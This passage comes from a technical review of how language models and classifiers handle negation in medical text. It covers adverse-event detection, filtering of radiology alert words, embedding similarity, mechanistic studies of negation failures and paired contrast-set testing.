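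Across the studies of clinical notes, Kim and colleagues found that models were consistently better at finding adverse events than at working out what caused them, which supports the view that cause is now the harder problem. One of the studies reported an F1 of 0.921 for GPT-4 at marking adverse reactions, using a prompt designed to correct its errors. A model that often misread denials would be unlikely to score that high, unless the test text contained few of them.

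The claim that plain denials have become a minor problem in clinical notes is based mostly on the 261 false positives from the cancer study. This conclusion is reasonable for large models that answer a direct question about one event at a time. It is much less certain for small models that mark words in a text, because the overall Edinburgh scores are a poor guide to how those models handle denials. For hypothetical and uncertain events, the 44 errors in the cancer study show that models still misread them, but not how often.

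The language models in the four studies also all date from 2024 or earlier, partly because hospitals restrict where patient records can go. Models such as GPT-4 weren't available on the secure system that holds the Edinburgh summaries, and Katz and colleagues ran everything on computers with no outside connection. Newer models may well do better on cause and timing, but we can't tell from these scores by how much.

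The largest gap in the evidence is how often models report adverse events that the notes deny, and a hospital could measure this with notes it already has. Reviewers would mark every denied event in a few hundred notes, run the model as usual, and count how many of those events it reported. Bejan and colleagues started from the model's errors, which shows what kinds of mistake it makes but not the error rate.

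## Negated findings in radiology reports

Researchers have measured how many denied findings various models recognise in radiology reports, a count that is missing for clinical notes. A radiologist first marked every denied finding in 6,000 reports from one Taiwanese hospital group. The models' task was specifically to detect negation, and they had thousands of examples to learn from. The best model recognised about 99% of the negated words it was scored on, but it also treated some real findings as negated.

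Chi Mei, a hospital group in Tainan, keeps a list of alert words such as "dissection" (a tear in the wall of an artery) and "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung). If one appears in a report, the software highlights it or pages a doctor. Many doctors don't read reports in full, so a highlight can help them notice a dangerous finding. But radiologists also name dangerous conditions to rule them out, and "No evidence of aortic dissection" triggers the same alert as a report of a real dissection. Doctors may start to ignore the highlights if too many are false.

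### Are 40% of the highlights false?

In *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection for Automated Important Finding*, Weng, Liu and Chen (2023) counted 11,480 occurrences of twelve alert words in 6,000 radiology reports. Of these, 4,529 (39.45%) were in negated statements or in speculation unrelated to any finding. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same reports in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection in Radiology Reports*, and they cite the earlier study when they write that up to 40% of highlighted terms are false positives.

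The figure is therefore an estimate of what would happen if software highlighted every occurrence. Nobody counted the alerts the hospital's system actually sent.

"Up to" is also misleading, because 39% is an average over the twelve words. The share of occurrences that were negated or irrelevant was 76% for "pneumothorax", 46% for "fracture" and 22% for "dissection". The average depends on how often each word occurs, and the researchers influenced that by searching for reports that contained the words. In the 1,000 reports they found by searching for five of the words, the share was only 25%. A department that mostly reads chest X-rays could have a much higher share.

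The figure may also underestimate false highlights overall, since it covers only negation and irrelevant speculation. For example, highlighting "neck dissection", which is an operation, would be a false alert, but the phrase contains no negation.

### What counts as negated

The annotators marked any text that should not trigger an alert. The table shows their categories and each one's share of the 19,465 marked statements.

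| Type | Example | Alert? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence negation | "No evidence of aortic dissection" | no | 84.1% |
| Symbol or shorthand | "(–) Metastasis" | no | 14.2% |
| Negative prefix | "Nontumoral lesion" | no | 0.7% |
| Speculation unrelated to a finding | "Suggest MRI to exclude hyperacute infarct if indicated", after a scan with no sign of an infarct | no | 1.0% |
| Speculation about a possible finding | "Rt parietal lobe acute infarct cannot be excluded" | yes | not marked |
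| Affirmed finding | "Rt parietal lobe acute infarct" | yes | not marked |

Speculation is the hardest category to define. The 2023 study treats "Liver tumor cannot be excluded by noncontrast CT" as irrelevant because the sentence describes a limit of the scan rather than something the radiologist saw. The infarct example in the table also uses "cannot be excluded", but the annotators kept it because the infarct may be a real finding. The two sentences have almost the same grammar, so a model has to learn the difference from the rest of the report or from medical knowledge.

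One radiologist labelled all the reports. For the 2026 study, a second doctor independently labelled 1,000 of them, and the two agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.957, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### How the models were compared

Weng and colleagues used 4,200 reports for training, 600 to decide when to stop training, and 1,200 for testing. If the marked statements were spread evenly across the reports, the training set contained about 13,600 of them, compared with 253 edited denials in NADE's training set.

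The researchers fine-tuned three transformer neural networks, BERT, Bio-ClinicalBERT and ALBERT (a version of BERT with fewer parameters), to label each word as text to keep or remove. They also tested three large language models, GPT-5.3 Chat, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-Plus. Each model's prompt contained ten labelled reports as examples, a description of the four types of text to remove, and an instruction to leave everything else unchanged.

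The scoring program then searched the remaining text for the twelve alert words. If the model had removed "thrombosis" from "No US evidence of thrombosis at bilateral lower extremities", it got full credit, even if it had left the end of the sentence in place. This scoring suits an alert system, but the task is easier than marking the exact scope of a negation, so the scores are not comparable with those on BioScope.

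As in the NegEx evaluation, a "positive" here is a negated word, so a false positive hides a real finding and a false negative leaves a negated word highlighted.

### Trained models against prompted ones

The table gives results on the 1,200 test reports, averaged over three runs with different training samples or examples. For the models trained on human labels, it shows results from the better of two ways of choosing the training reports.

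| Model | Learned from | F1 | Recall, sentence negation | Recall, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4,200 reports, human labels | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.968 |
| Bio-ClinicalBERT | 4,200 reports, human labels | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| ALBERT | 4,200 reports, human labels | 0.982 | 0.992 | 0.968 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 10 examples | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 4 | 10 examples | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.815 |
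| Qwen3.6-Plus | 10 examples | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.937 |
| ALBERT | 4,200 reports, GPT-5.3 Chat labels | 0.972 | 0.989 | 0.937 |
| Bio-ClinicalBERT | 4,200 reports, GPT-5.3 Chat labels | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.919 |
| BERT | 4,200 reports, GPT-5.3 Chat labels | 0.949 | 0.990 | 0.661 |

The trained models had a small advantage over GPT-5.3 Chat, averaging 0.009 across all the larger training sets (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.017). Their lead over Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-Plus was clearer, but the researchers had refined the instruction on GPT-5.3 Chat, which may have put the other two at a disadvantage.

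Nearly every model did well on sentence negation. Results for symbols such as "(–)" varied more, and Gemma 4 missed almost a fifth of them. The test set had only nine alert words in irrelevant speculation, too few to compare models. It had no alert words with a negative prefix, such as "nontumoral", so the study doesn't show whether the models can handle them.

The last three rows show a cheaper way to train a small model, using labels written by a large language model. Labelling 4,200 reports by hand would take an estimated 63 to 126 hours. GPT-5.3 Chat would label them for about $76, plus 6 to 12 hours of an expert's time to write the instruction. Once trained, the small model ALBERT processed the 1,200 test reports in 57 seconds for about one cent, compared with 35 minutes and $21.80 for GPT-5.3 Chat.

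Models trained this way scored slightly lower than those trained on human labels, by an average of 0.022 on the larger training sets. Labels from GPT-5.3 Chat were not significantly better for training than those from the two weaker language models.

BERT's low recall on symbols in the last row is odd. GPT-5.3 Chat recognised 97% of the symbols in the test reports, so the training labels it produced for them were probably good, and ALBERT learned fairly well from the same labels. Random variation in one or more of BERT's training runs may partly explain the low recall.

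### How much training data is enough

The models trained on 42 to 840 human-labeled reports had an average F1 of roughly 0.964. This was 0.010 below GPT-5.3 Chat, a difference that could be due to chance. With 1,260 to 4,200 reports, their average F1 was roughly 0.983, which was 0.009 above GPT-5.3 Chat. Weng and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the common types of negation by about 500 reports.

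A small number of labelled reports can be enough here, partly because each report contains about three marked statements on average. Even 42 reports would supply around 136 examples.

Labels that apply to a whole report give a model less to learn from. In *PromptRad*, Lin, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained models on 32 liver CT reports, each labelled only with the findings it contained. The rarest finding, haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels), appeared in two or three reports. A conventionally fine-tuned PubMedBERT had an average F1 of 58.6% over seven findings, while GPT-4 reached 88.7% with no examples.

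Lin and colleagues raised the small model's score to 89.2% by adding a sentence with a blank to each report and training the model to answer by filling the blank with the name of a finding. BERT models learn a similar task in their original training. The model correctly handled denials such as "No imaging evidence of cirrhosis" that a rule-based program had misread. But the 89.2% also depends on recognising synonyms, such as "fatty liver" for steatosis, so it does not measure negation alone.

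### From F1 to wrong alerts

An F1 of 0.985 doesn't tell a hospital how many alerts will be wrong. The paper doesn't list precision for each model, but the published F1 and recall are enough to work it out. The test reports contain 1,160 negated alert words: 982 in sentence negations, 169 with symbols and nine in irrelevant speculation. Weighting BERT's recall by these numbers gives 0.990 overall, so it recognised about 1,149 and missed 11. Precision then follows from the definition of F1:

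Precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.985 × 0.990 / (1.980 − 0.985) = 0.980

If 1,149 correct removals are 98.0% of all removals, BERT also removed about 24 alert words it should have kept. The next table gives the same estimates for other models.

| Filter | False highlights left | Real findings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,160 | 0 |
| BERT, human labels | 11 | 24 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 17 | 44 |
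| ALBERT, GPT-5.3 Chat labels | 23 | 42 |
| Gemma 4 | 57 | 42 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 61 | 54 |

BERT removes 99% of the false highlights, but it also removes the highlight from about one real or possible finding in every 50 reports. Over 100,000 similar reports, about 2,000 findings would lose their highlights. Fewer patients would be affected, because the words remain in the report and another mention of the same finding may still be highlighted. But if the software also uses the filter to decide whether to page a doctor, a wrongly filtered finding could mean that no doctor is paged.

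F1 makes the models look more alike than they are. BERT and GPT-5.3 Chat differ by only 0.011 in F1, but GPT-5.3 Chat hides nearly twice as many real findings. Gemma 4 hides about as many as GPT-5.3 Chat, and its F1 is lower because of the false highlights it leaves, more than half of which involve symbols. A hospital that cares most about missed findings would have little reason to prefer GPT-5.3 Chat to Gemma 4.

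### The errors that remain

About two thirds of BERT's errors are real findings that it treats as negated. Symbols account for 15% of the negated alert words but about half of the ones BERT misses.

Weng and colleagues compared two versions of ALBERT, one trained on human labels and the other on labels from GPT-5.3 Chat. They reviewed 29 alert words that only the human-label version classified correctly. GPT-5.3 Chat had made the same mistake on 13 of them. On the other 16, the version trained on its labels missed 11 real findings and five negations, four of which were written with symbols. The review excludes errors that both versions made, which are probably the hardest cases, and Weng and colleagues did not analyse the best model's errors.

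Even a perfect filter would not help if the radiologist wrote "no" by mistake or left it out. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) tested whether models could spot negation errors in reports. The best, a fine-tuned Llama-3-70B, had an F1 of 0.769, and GPT-4 reached 0.741 with only an instruction. These models are older, but their scores suggest that noticing a wrong negation is much harder than interpreting a correct one.

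### Familiar patients and familiar phrases

Of the 1,111 patients in the test set, 253 also had reports in the training or validation set, so a model might have benefited from repeated wording. Excluding these patients changed the F1 scores by no more than 0.006 and didn't change BERT's at all, so the overlap doesn't explain the high scores.

Even with those patients removed, the wording remains familiar, because the same 78 doctors wrote the reports in all three sets and their denials follow a few patterns. In the 2023 study, 95% of sentence negations began with "no", "without", "not" or "none", and 87% of the symbolic ones used a bracketed sign such as "(–)". Together these forms cover 92% of all marked statements. Patients' tweets are much less uniform, so a high score on these reports is weak evidence that a model would classify "zero issues so far" correctly.

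Handwritten rules still misread some of these formulaic phrases. A version of NegEx that Weng, Liu and Chen had adapted to the reports reached an F1 of 0.921, compared with 0.991 for ALBERT. It missed the "No" in "1.No evidence of tumor" because there was no space before it, and it wrongly marked the tumour as absent in "No improvement of the tumor".

The 2023 study used different alert words to find its training and test reports, so that the test would be less familiar to the models. But the error counts imply only about 2,130 alert words in the test set, while the five words used to find the test reports occur 5,135 times in the whole collection. More than half of those occurrences must have been in the reports used to develop the models, so the words were not new to ALBERT.

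### Other hospitals

Neither study tested its models at an outside hospital. Su, Babore and Kahn (2024) ran such a test in *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports*, applying CAN-BERT, a model trained on other hospitals' clinical text, to 984 reports from a US health system. On 2,800 medical terms, of which nearly 400 were negated, it had a precision of 0.768, a recall of 0.785 and an F1 of 0.777.

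The drop from 0.985 to 0.777 can't be attributed to the change of hospitals alone. Su and colleagues also drew their terms from three large medical vocabularies instead of a list of twelve words, and they counted "No clear pneumothorax" as not negated, a convention that a model trained elsewhere would be unlikely to have learned.

The 2023 study makes a more direct comparison because it kept the test reports and labels the same. NegBERT, a negation program trained on consumer reviews, had an F1 of 0.393 on the Taiwanese reports. After Weng, Liu and Chen retrained it on the hospital's own reports, it reached 0.981. Performance should drop less between hospitals, because another hospital's radiology reports would be more like the Taiwanese ones than consumer reviews are, but neither study measured this.

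## Why trained models misread negation

BERT can learn to handle negation. After training on thousands of marked negations, it recognised about 99% of the negated alert words in the Taiwanese radiology reports. But after training on ordinary ADE tweets, it marked about one side effect per denial in NADE.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for failures like these. The training data may contain too few denials for a model to learn from. The model may internally represent a denied adverse effect and a reported one with nearly the same numbers. Or it may process the negation correctly but still give the wrong answer because another process outweighs it.

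### Training data that rewards a shortcut

A classifier learns by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors on labelled examples. If a crude rule already labels nearly all of them correctly, further training has little left to correct. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. These invented counts for 10,000 tweets show how well the rule "names a side effect" can work as a shortcut.

| Tweets | ADE | No ADE |
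|---|---|---|
| Name an effect, no negation word | 750 | 90 |
| Name an effect, with a negation word | 150 | 10 |
| Name no effect | 0 | 9,000 |

The ten tweets in the second row are denials, such as "No nausea on metformin". The 150 beside them report an ADE and happen to contain a negation, like the earlier citalopram example. The 90 mention an effect for another reason, such as a headache that the drug is supposed to treat.

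A classifier that flags every tweet naming an effect makes 100 errors and has an F1 of 0.947. If it also classified every denial correctly, it would make 90 errors and reach 0.952. Learning how negation works would therefore improve F1 by only half a point. The labels don't help either, because the ten denials have the same "no ADE" label as 9,000 tweets that mention no effect.

In this example, a negation word is even evidence for an ADE rather than against one. Among tweets that name an effect, 94% of those with a negation word report an ADE, compared with 89% of those without one.

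Now suppose a team adds 250 edited denials, all labelled "no ADE", much as Scaboro and colleagues did with NADE. The next table shows how many errors three rules would make on the training tweets. The last column shows the errors if the team also adds 250 control sentences, all labelled "ADE".

| Rule for flagging a tweet | Original tweets | With 250 denials | With 250 denials and 250 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
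| It names an effect | 100 | 350 | 350 |
| It names an effect and has no negation word | 240 | 240 | 490 |
| It names an effect and doesn't deny it | 90 | 90 | 90 |

With the denials added, the original shortcut makes the most errors of the three rules. A new shortcut, treating any negation word as a sign of "no ADE", makes fewer errors, even though it misses all 150 real reports that contain a negation word. Reading the denials properly still gives the fewest errors, so a capable model may learn to do it. A model that only partly learns to do this would score much better on denials but worse on reports like "I can't sleep". Adding the controls removes this problem because neither shortcut then works well.

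The results on tweets fit this account. Training with edited denials reduced BERT's false positives on NADE but also lowered its recall. The two classifiers that MacPhail and colleagues trained with such tweets did much better on denials than on controls, though the low control scores may have another cause.

A bias against negated text can also arise without edited tweets. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* reports that open models tended to classify negated statements as hallucinations, even though the researchers had balanced the labels in most of the data. These were general-purpose models that the researchers had not fine-tuned on denials.

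### Common and uncommon negations

Negation is not rare in the text that models learn from, but some cues are far more common than others. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites a count that found negation in over 13% of sentences in biomedical papers. In the Wikipedia sentences that Tan and Blanco collected, "not" made up 42% of the single-word cues, while most of the negations formed with a prefix or suffix, such as "uncomfortable", were each rare.

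Tan and Blanco tested whether extra training with different negation cues would help. They trained models to predict from a Wikipedia sentence whether the next sentence contained a negation, a task that needs no human labels. Separate versions of the training used prefixes and suffixes, single words such as "not", and phrases such as "no longer". They then tested the models on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negations.

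RoBERTa-large, a model similar to BERT, improved from 54.1% to 68.0% after training on prefixes and suffixes, compared with 65.2% after training on single words and 65.4% after training on phrases. Tan and Blanco suggest that models gain more from less familiar forms because they already handle "not" fairly well.

The prefix advantage may be small. When Tan and Blanco limited each version to six cues with equal numbers of examples, RoBERTa scored 66.4% with prefixes and suffixes and 66.1% with single words. Much of RoBERTa's improvement also had little to do with negation, because it reached 63.9% after further training on affirmative sentences alone. The other three models in that comparison got worse with affirmative training, but their best gains from negation training were only 0.7 to 3.3 points.

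The largest model in the study had 3 billion parameters, and none of the tests involved side effects. If the finding also applies to side effects, a team writing denials for an ADE classifier should include "pain-free" and "unaffected" as well as "no pain". It would also need controls such as "unable to sleep", where the prefix is part of the effect.

### A preference for "Yes"

A model can score low on questions whose answer is "No" without misreading a negation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on questions drawn from clinical guidelines written as ordinary prose. It answered 56.3% of all the questions correctly, but only 31.6% of those whose correct answer was "No".

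Wang and Chen attribute this to difficulty with negative wording, particularly double negation. In their example, a guideline states that adding dry needling to physical therapy for neck pain "provides no added benefit", and the model answered that it helps. But they appear to have asked the questions without showing the model the guideline. If so, the model can't have misread the "no", and a tendency to answer "Yes" when unsure is a better explanation.

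The results on their questions from Cochrane reviews, which combine many medical studies, support the same conclusion. GPT-4o-mini got 60.3% of the questions right, but the correct answer was "Yes" for 61% of them, so always answering "Yes" would have done about as well. The model was right on 78% of the questions whose answer was "Yes" and 40% of those whose answer was "No".

GPT-5, released in August 2025, correctly answered "No" to 65% of the questions where that was the right answer. GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy rose to 91.6% when Wang and Chen gave it the abstract of the right review, which suggests that it could interpret most negative findings when it was given them.

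An ADE test can produce the same confusion. A model that labels 80% of all sentences "ADE" will misclassify most denials even if it responds to every "no".

### Similar vectors for opposite statements

Software often compares texts by turning each into a vector, a list of numbers. An encoder such as BERT produces a vector of several hundred numbers for each word, and a program can average these to represent the whole text. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two vectors a and b point in the same direction:

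cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means that the two have nothing in common.

The simplest vectors count words. "Nausea on metformin" and "No nausea on metformin" share three words, so their cosine similarity is 3 / √(3 × 4), or 0.87. "Sick to my stomach since starting metformin" shares only one word with "Nausea on metformin", so their similarity is 1 / √(3 × 7), or 0.22. By this measure, the denial is much closer to the report than the paraphrase is.

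Modern encoders handle paraphrases better because they learn to give similar vectors to phrases that appear in similar contexts. This training moves "sick to my stomach" closer to "nausea". It does little to move "no nausea" away from "nausea", because the two appear in the same kinds of notes, beside the same drugs and symptoms.

The size of the effect depends on the encoder. *NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) provides an indirect measurement for a medical encoder. NSIDDx is an experimental diagnosis program that records each symptom as present (+1), denied (−1) or not mentioned (0). To do this, it matches the wording in a case report to terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of abnormal findings. If it finds no literal match, it compares vectors and accepts a term with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

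Singh tested the approach on 750 published case reports and found 26 denied symptoms that it had matched to affirmative terms and counted as evidence of disease. The approach matched a denial of haemoptysis (coughing up blood) to "Hemoptysis", and "No remarkable family history" to hereditary fructose intolerance. Singh describes these as matches by meaning, which implies that each pair reached the 0.7 threshold.

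In a third, less clear example, the program matched a denial of pain to "Pain insensitivity", the inability to feel pain. Both phrases describe an absence of pain, so the encoder may have represented the negation quite well, but the program treated a normal absence of pain as a disorder.

Singh doesn't give the total number of denied symptoms, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 26. The threshold is also untested, and a stricter one might have prevented some of the matches.

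The program also made the opposite error. In a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the language model listed seven symptoms as absent, six of which the report had not explicitly denied. Removing the false denials raised the correct diagnosis's score from −0.024 to 0.073.

### A search for contradicting evidence

The same problem could affect software that searches the medical literature. TREC 2025 BioGen, a public competition for systems that answer biomedical questions, included a task to find articles that contradict a given statement. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) compared several system designs for this task.

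They scored each design by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). If rankᵢ is the position of the first correct article for claim i, and N is the number of claims, then

MRR = (1/N) × Σ 1/rankᵢ

A claim with no correct article in the results contributes zero. If the first correct article ranks first for one claim and fourth for another, and a third claim has no correct article, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or 0.42.

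One design used dense retrieval, which returns the texts whose vectors are closest to the query. Its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for contradicting evidence was 0.023, about the same as ranking the first correct article 43rd for every claim. Sahoo and colleagues call this "Semantic Collapse", meaning that the vectors did not distinguish a negated statement from an affirmative one.

Sahoo and colleagues ran their comparison on SciFact, a public collection of 5,183 abstracts, because TREC had not released correct answers for developers to use. The result is therefore not an official TREC score. The test covered 124 claims with supporting evidence and 64 with contradicting evidence.

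| Search method | MRR, supporting evidence | MRR, contradicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| Keywords and vectors | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Vectors, 25 reworded queries | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Vectors, NegEx filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| Keywords, NegEx filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The other rows suggest that similar vectors probably do not explain the 0.023. Keyword search uses no vectors, but it scored only 0.109, and adding vectors raised the score to 0.385. Vector search also did slightly better than keyword search once a NegEx-based filter had discarded sentences without a negation phrase. The vectors were evidently good enough to find the contradicting abstracts, but the system needed something else to distinguish them from abstracts that agreed with the claim.

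The design that scored 0.023 also ranked its results with its own formula. It took the estimated probability that an article contradicts the claim, subtracted half the probability that it agrees, and added a bonus for negation words. Sahoo and colleagues write that this formula probably pushed relevant contradictions down the list.

In the competition, their keyword system with the filter ranked second among teams at finding contradicting articles, with an F1 of only 8.57%. The task is hard for systems with or without vectors.

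### Close together but still separable

Similar vectors are a problem for software that relies on the distance between them, such as search engines and programs that match symptoms to a dictionary. They matter less for a fine-tuned classifier, which can learn to give a large weight to a small difference.

Suppose the vector for "nausea on metformin" has length 1, and adding "no" moves it by 0.3 at right angles to the original. The cosine similarity is 1 / √(1 + 0.3²), or 0.96, so a search engine would treat the two texts as nearly identical. But a classifier that uses only the component in the new direction gets 0 for the report and 0.3 for the denial, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them.

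BERT's results on radiology reports show that a fine-tuned model can tell similar vectors apart. For an ADE classifier, similar vectors are therefore probably a smaller obstacle than training data that the model can fit without learning to distinguish them.

### Late layers that outweigh the negation

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a direction of this kind inside large language models. These models process text in a series of layers. In each layer, a component called attention copies information from one word to another, and a second component then processes each word separately. By the fourth layer, a simple classifier could distinguish "an amphibian" from "not an amphibian" with nearly perfect accuracy, using the vector at "amphibian".

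The models still often gave the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues used 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same sentence with "indeed" in place of "not". They chose one correct answer for each prompt, here "dog" for the first and "frog" for the second. A model passed if it scored the correct word higher than the other, so guessing would pass about 50% of the time.

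They tested six open models of about 7 billion parameters that had not had the later training that turns such models into chatbots. The table shows the models' accuracy on each kind of prompt. The last column comes from an experiment described below the table.

| Model | Affirmative prompts | Negated prompts | Negated prompts, late attention restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
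| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

The word "not" moved the models' scores towards the correct answer in 95% to 98% of pairs, but often too little to change which word scored higher.

To find out what was interfering with it, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that the position that produces the answer could draw only on itself and a meaningless marker at the start of the text. This stopped the late layers from receiving more information from the prompt, and accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points. Accuracy on affirmative prompts changed little.

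Zhou and colleagues conclude that some late attention components follow a shortcut, linking "amphibian" directly to "frog" regardless of how earlier layers processed the "not". Helpful and harmful layers can be close together. In Llama 3.1, blocking attention around layer 14 made negated answers much worse, while blocking it around layer 17 improved them.

The shortcut seems to form early in training. Across saved versions of OLMo 2, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply, then recovered to around 50%. This suggests the model learned which words go together before it learned to correct for negation.

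Restricting late attention helped, but the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong. Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they report results on, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

### Corrections that are too weak

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in newer models trained as chatbots. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city other than Madrid is a correct answer to the second question. The next table shows how often each model gave the same answer to both, counting only cases where it answered the first question correctly.

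| Model | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are recent commercial models, so the problem is not limited to small or old ones. But few people would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model might reasonably treat it as a typo. These rates don't show how often the same models would misread "no nausea".

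Yoon and colleagues studied the process most closely in Gemma 3 12B. When the question contains a negation, some attention components draw less on "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Others draw more on "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Individual units in the later layers then promote a particular city, such as "Paris".

The process also occurs when the model fails, but more weakly. In cases the model got right, one attention component gave "Spain" and similar words 36% of its attention without negation and 9% with it. In cases the model got wrong, the share fell only from 38% to 17%. Models also repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

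A model's preference for certain answers causes a second kind of failure. If the model tends to answer "Paris" to negated questions about capitals, it is especially likely to answer "What is not the capital of France?" incorrectly.

### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues propose a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), that strengthens the correction most where the original answer was most confident. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next word. If x is the original question and x′ the negated one, the method sets target scores of

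target = logit(x) + β × [logit(x′) − logit(x)], with β ≥ 1

With β = 1, the target is the model's response to the negated question. Larger values of β exaggerate the change the negation causes. The method uses the smallest β that puts some other word ahead of the original answer by at least α × m, where m is the original answer's lead over the runner-up on the original question and α is a fixed setting.

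Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" scores 6 on the original question, so m is 4. On the negated question they score 8 and 7, so the model still answers "Madrid". The negation lowered "Madrid" by 2 and raised "Paris" by 1. If α is 0.5, "Paris" has to lead by 2. Setting β to 2 doubles both changes, which gives "Madrid" 6 and "Paris" 8, a lead of exactly 2.

The model then learns to match the probabilities that these targets imply and is penalized for changing its answers to ordinary questions. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B this way on one of their six question sets. On new questions from that set, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. On the other five sets, it rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. Average scores on four general tests fell by less than half a point.

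Ordinary fine-tuning on negated questions did equally well by this measure, reaching 96.8% on the first set, but the model learned a new shortcut, which was to give the most common answer in each category. Those answers rose from 9% to about 92% of its output. When the most common answer was also the one to avoid, the model changed its answer in only 18.8% of cases, down from 34.2% before training. An ADE classifier whose only negated training examples are labelled "no ADE" is at similar risk of learning a shortcut.

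### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both teams found that models respond to negation even when they give the wrong answer, but too weakly to overcome the association between the question and its usual answer. Both also report that negation makes the original answer less likely and alternatives more likely.

They disagree about where the alternatives come from. Zhou and colleagues find that the model mainly builds a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" leads to "solid". In over 80% of examples, the words the middle layers promoted most included some related to the negated phrase, though another language model judged which words were related. Yoon and colleagues find that the model promotes a generally favoured answer and doesn't reliably adjust it to the answer it should exclude.

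The questions may explain much of this difference. "Not gas" has natural opposites, but thousands of cities are "not the capital of Spain", and a model can answer nearly every question of that kind correctly by naming the same city each time.

The accounts also disagree about where the failure occurs. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to late attention, and restricting that attention cut the models' errors on negated prompts by 18% to 38%. When Yoon and colleagues removed the contribution of selected attention components in failed cases, only about 5% of the answers changed, while doubling the effect of the units that promote alternatives changed 41%. This suggests that a weak correction matters more than a strong shortcut, at least in Gemma 3 12B. The comparison between the studies is rough, though, because Zhou and colleagues blocked all attention in many layers and Yoon and colleagues changed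 only selected components.

### From general questions to side effects

Both teams worked with general questions, so applying their findings to ADE classifiers is an inference. Their models generate an answer word by word, while a classifier chooses between two labels. Most of the ADE models described earlier are also small BERT-type encoders, and fine-tuning may have changed the layers that produce the final decision.

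If the link between confidence and repeated answers also holds for ADE classifiers, they should misread "no nausea on metformin" more often than "no hiccups on metformin", because nausea is a common side effect of metformin and hiccups are not. A tester could check this by measuring a classifier's confidence in the affirmed sentences and comparing it with its errors on the matching denials.

That result would not establish the cause, because training data would produce the same pattern. A collection of tweets will contain far more reports of nausea on metformin than of hiccups, so a classifier trained on it would learn a stronger shortcut from metformin to nausea. Restricting attention in the later layers of a fine-tuned ADE classifier would be a more direct test. If the classifier stopped flagging denials but still flagged real reports, its earlier layers must have been processing the negation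 correctly.

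## Building and scoring a paired test suite

A paired test gives a classifier two nearly identical sentences, one that denies a side effect and one that reports it. The classifier passes only if it labels both correctly. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) developed the general method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They took examples from ten existing test sets and made small edits, most of which changed the correct label. They call an original and its edited versions a contrast set, and count a model as consistent only if it gets every example in the set right.

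The table shows results for four of the ten tasks, as percentages.

| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Whole sets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review favourable? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last task uses pairs like "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", where "with forks" describes the eating and "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. The program that scored 17.3% on whole sets gets 95.7% on a standard grammar test, yet it almost never changed its answer when the final words changed. The edited examples weren't much harder for people. On film reviews, researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

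A drug-safety team can build the same kind of test for denied adverse effects. Gardner and colleagues estimate that, for many language tasks, one person can produce 1,000 examples in about a week.

### Fix the labelling rule

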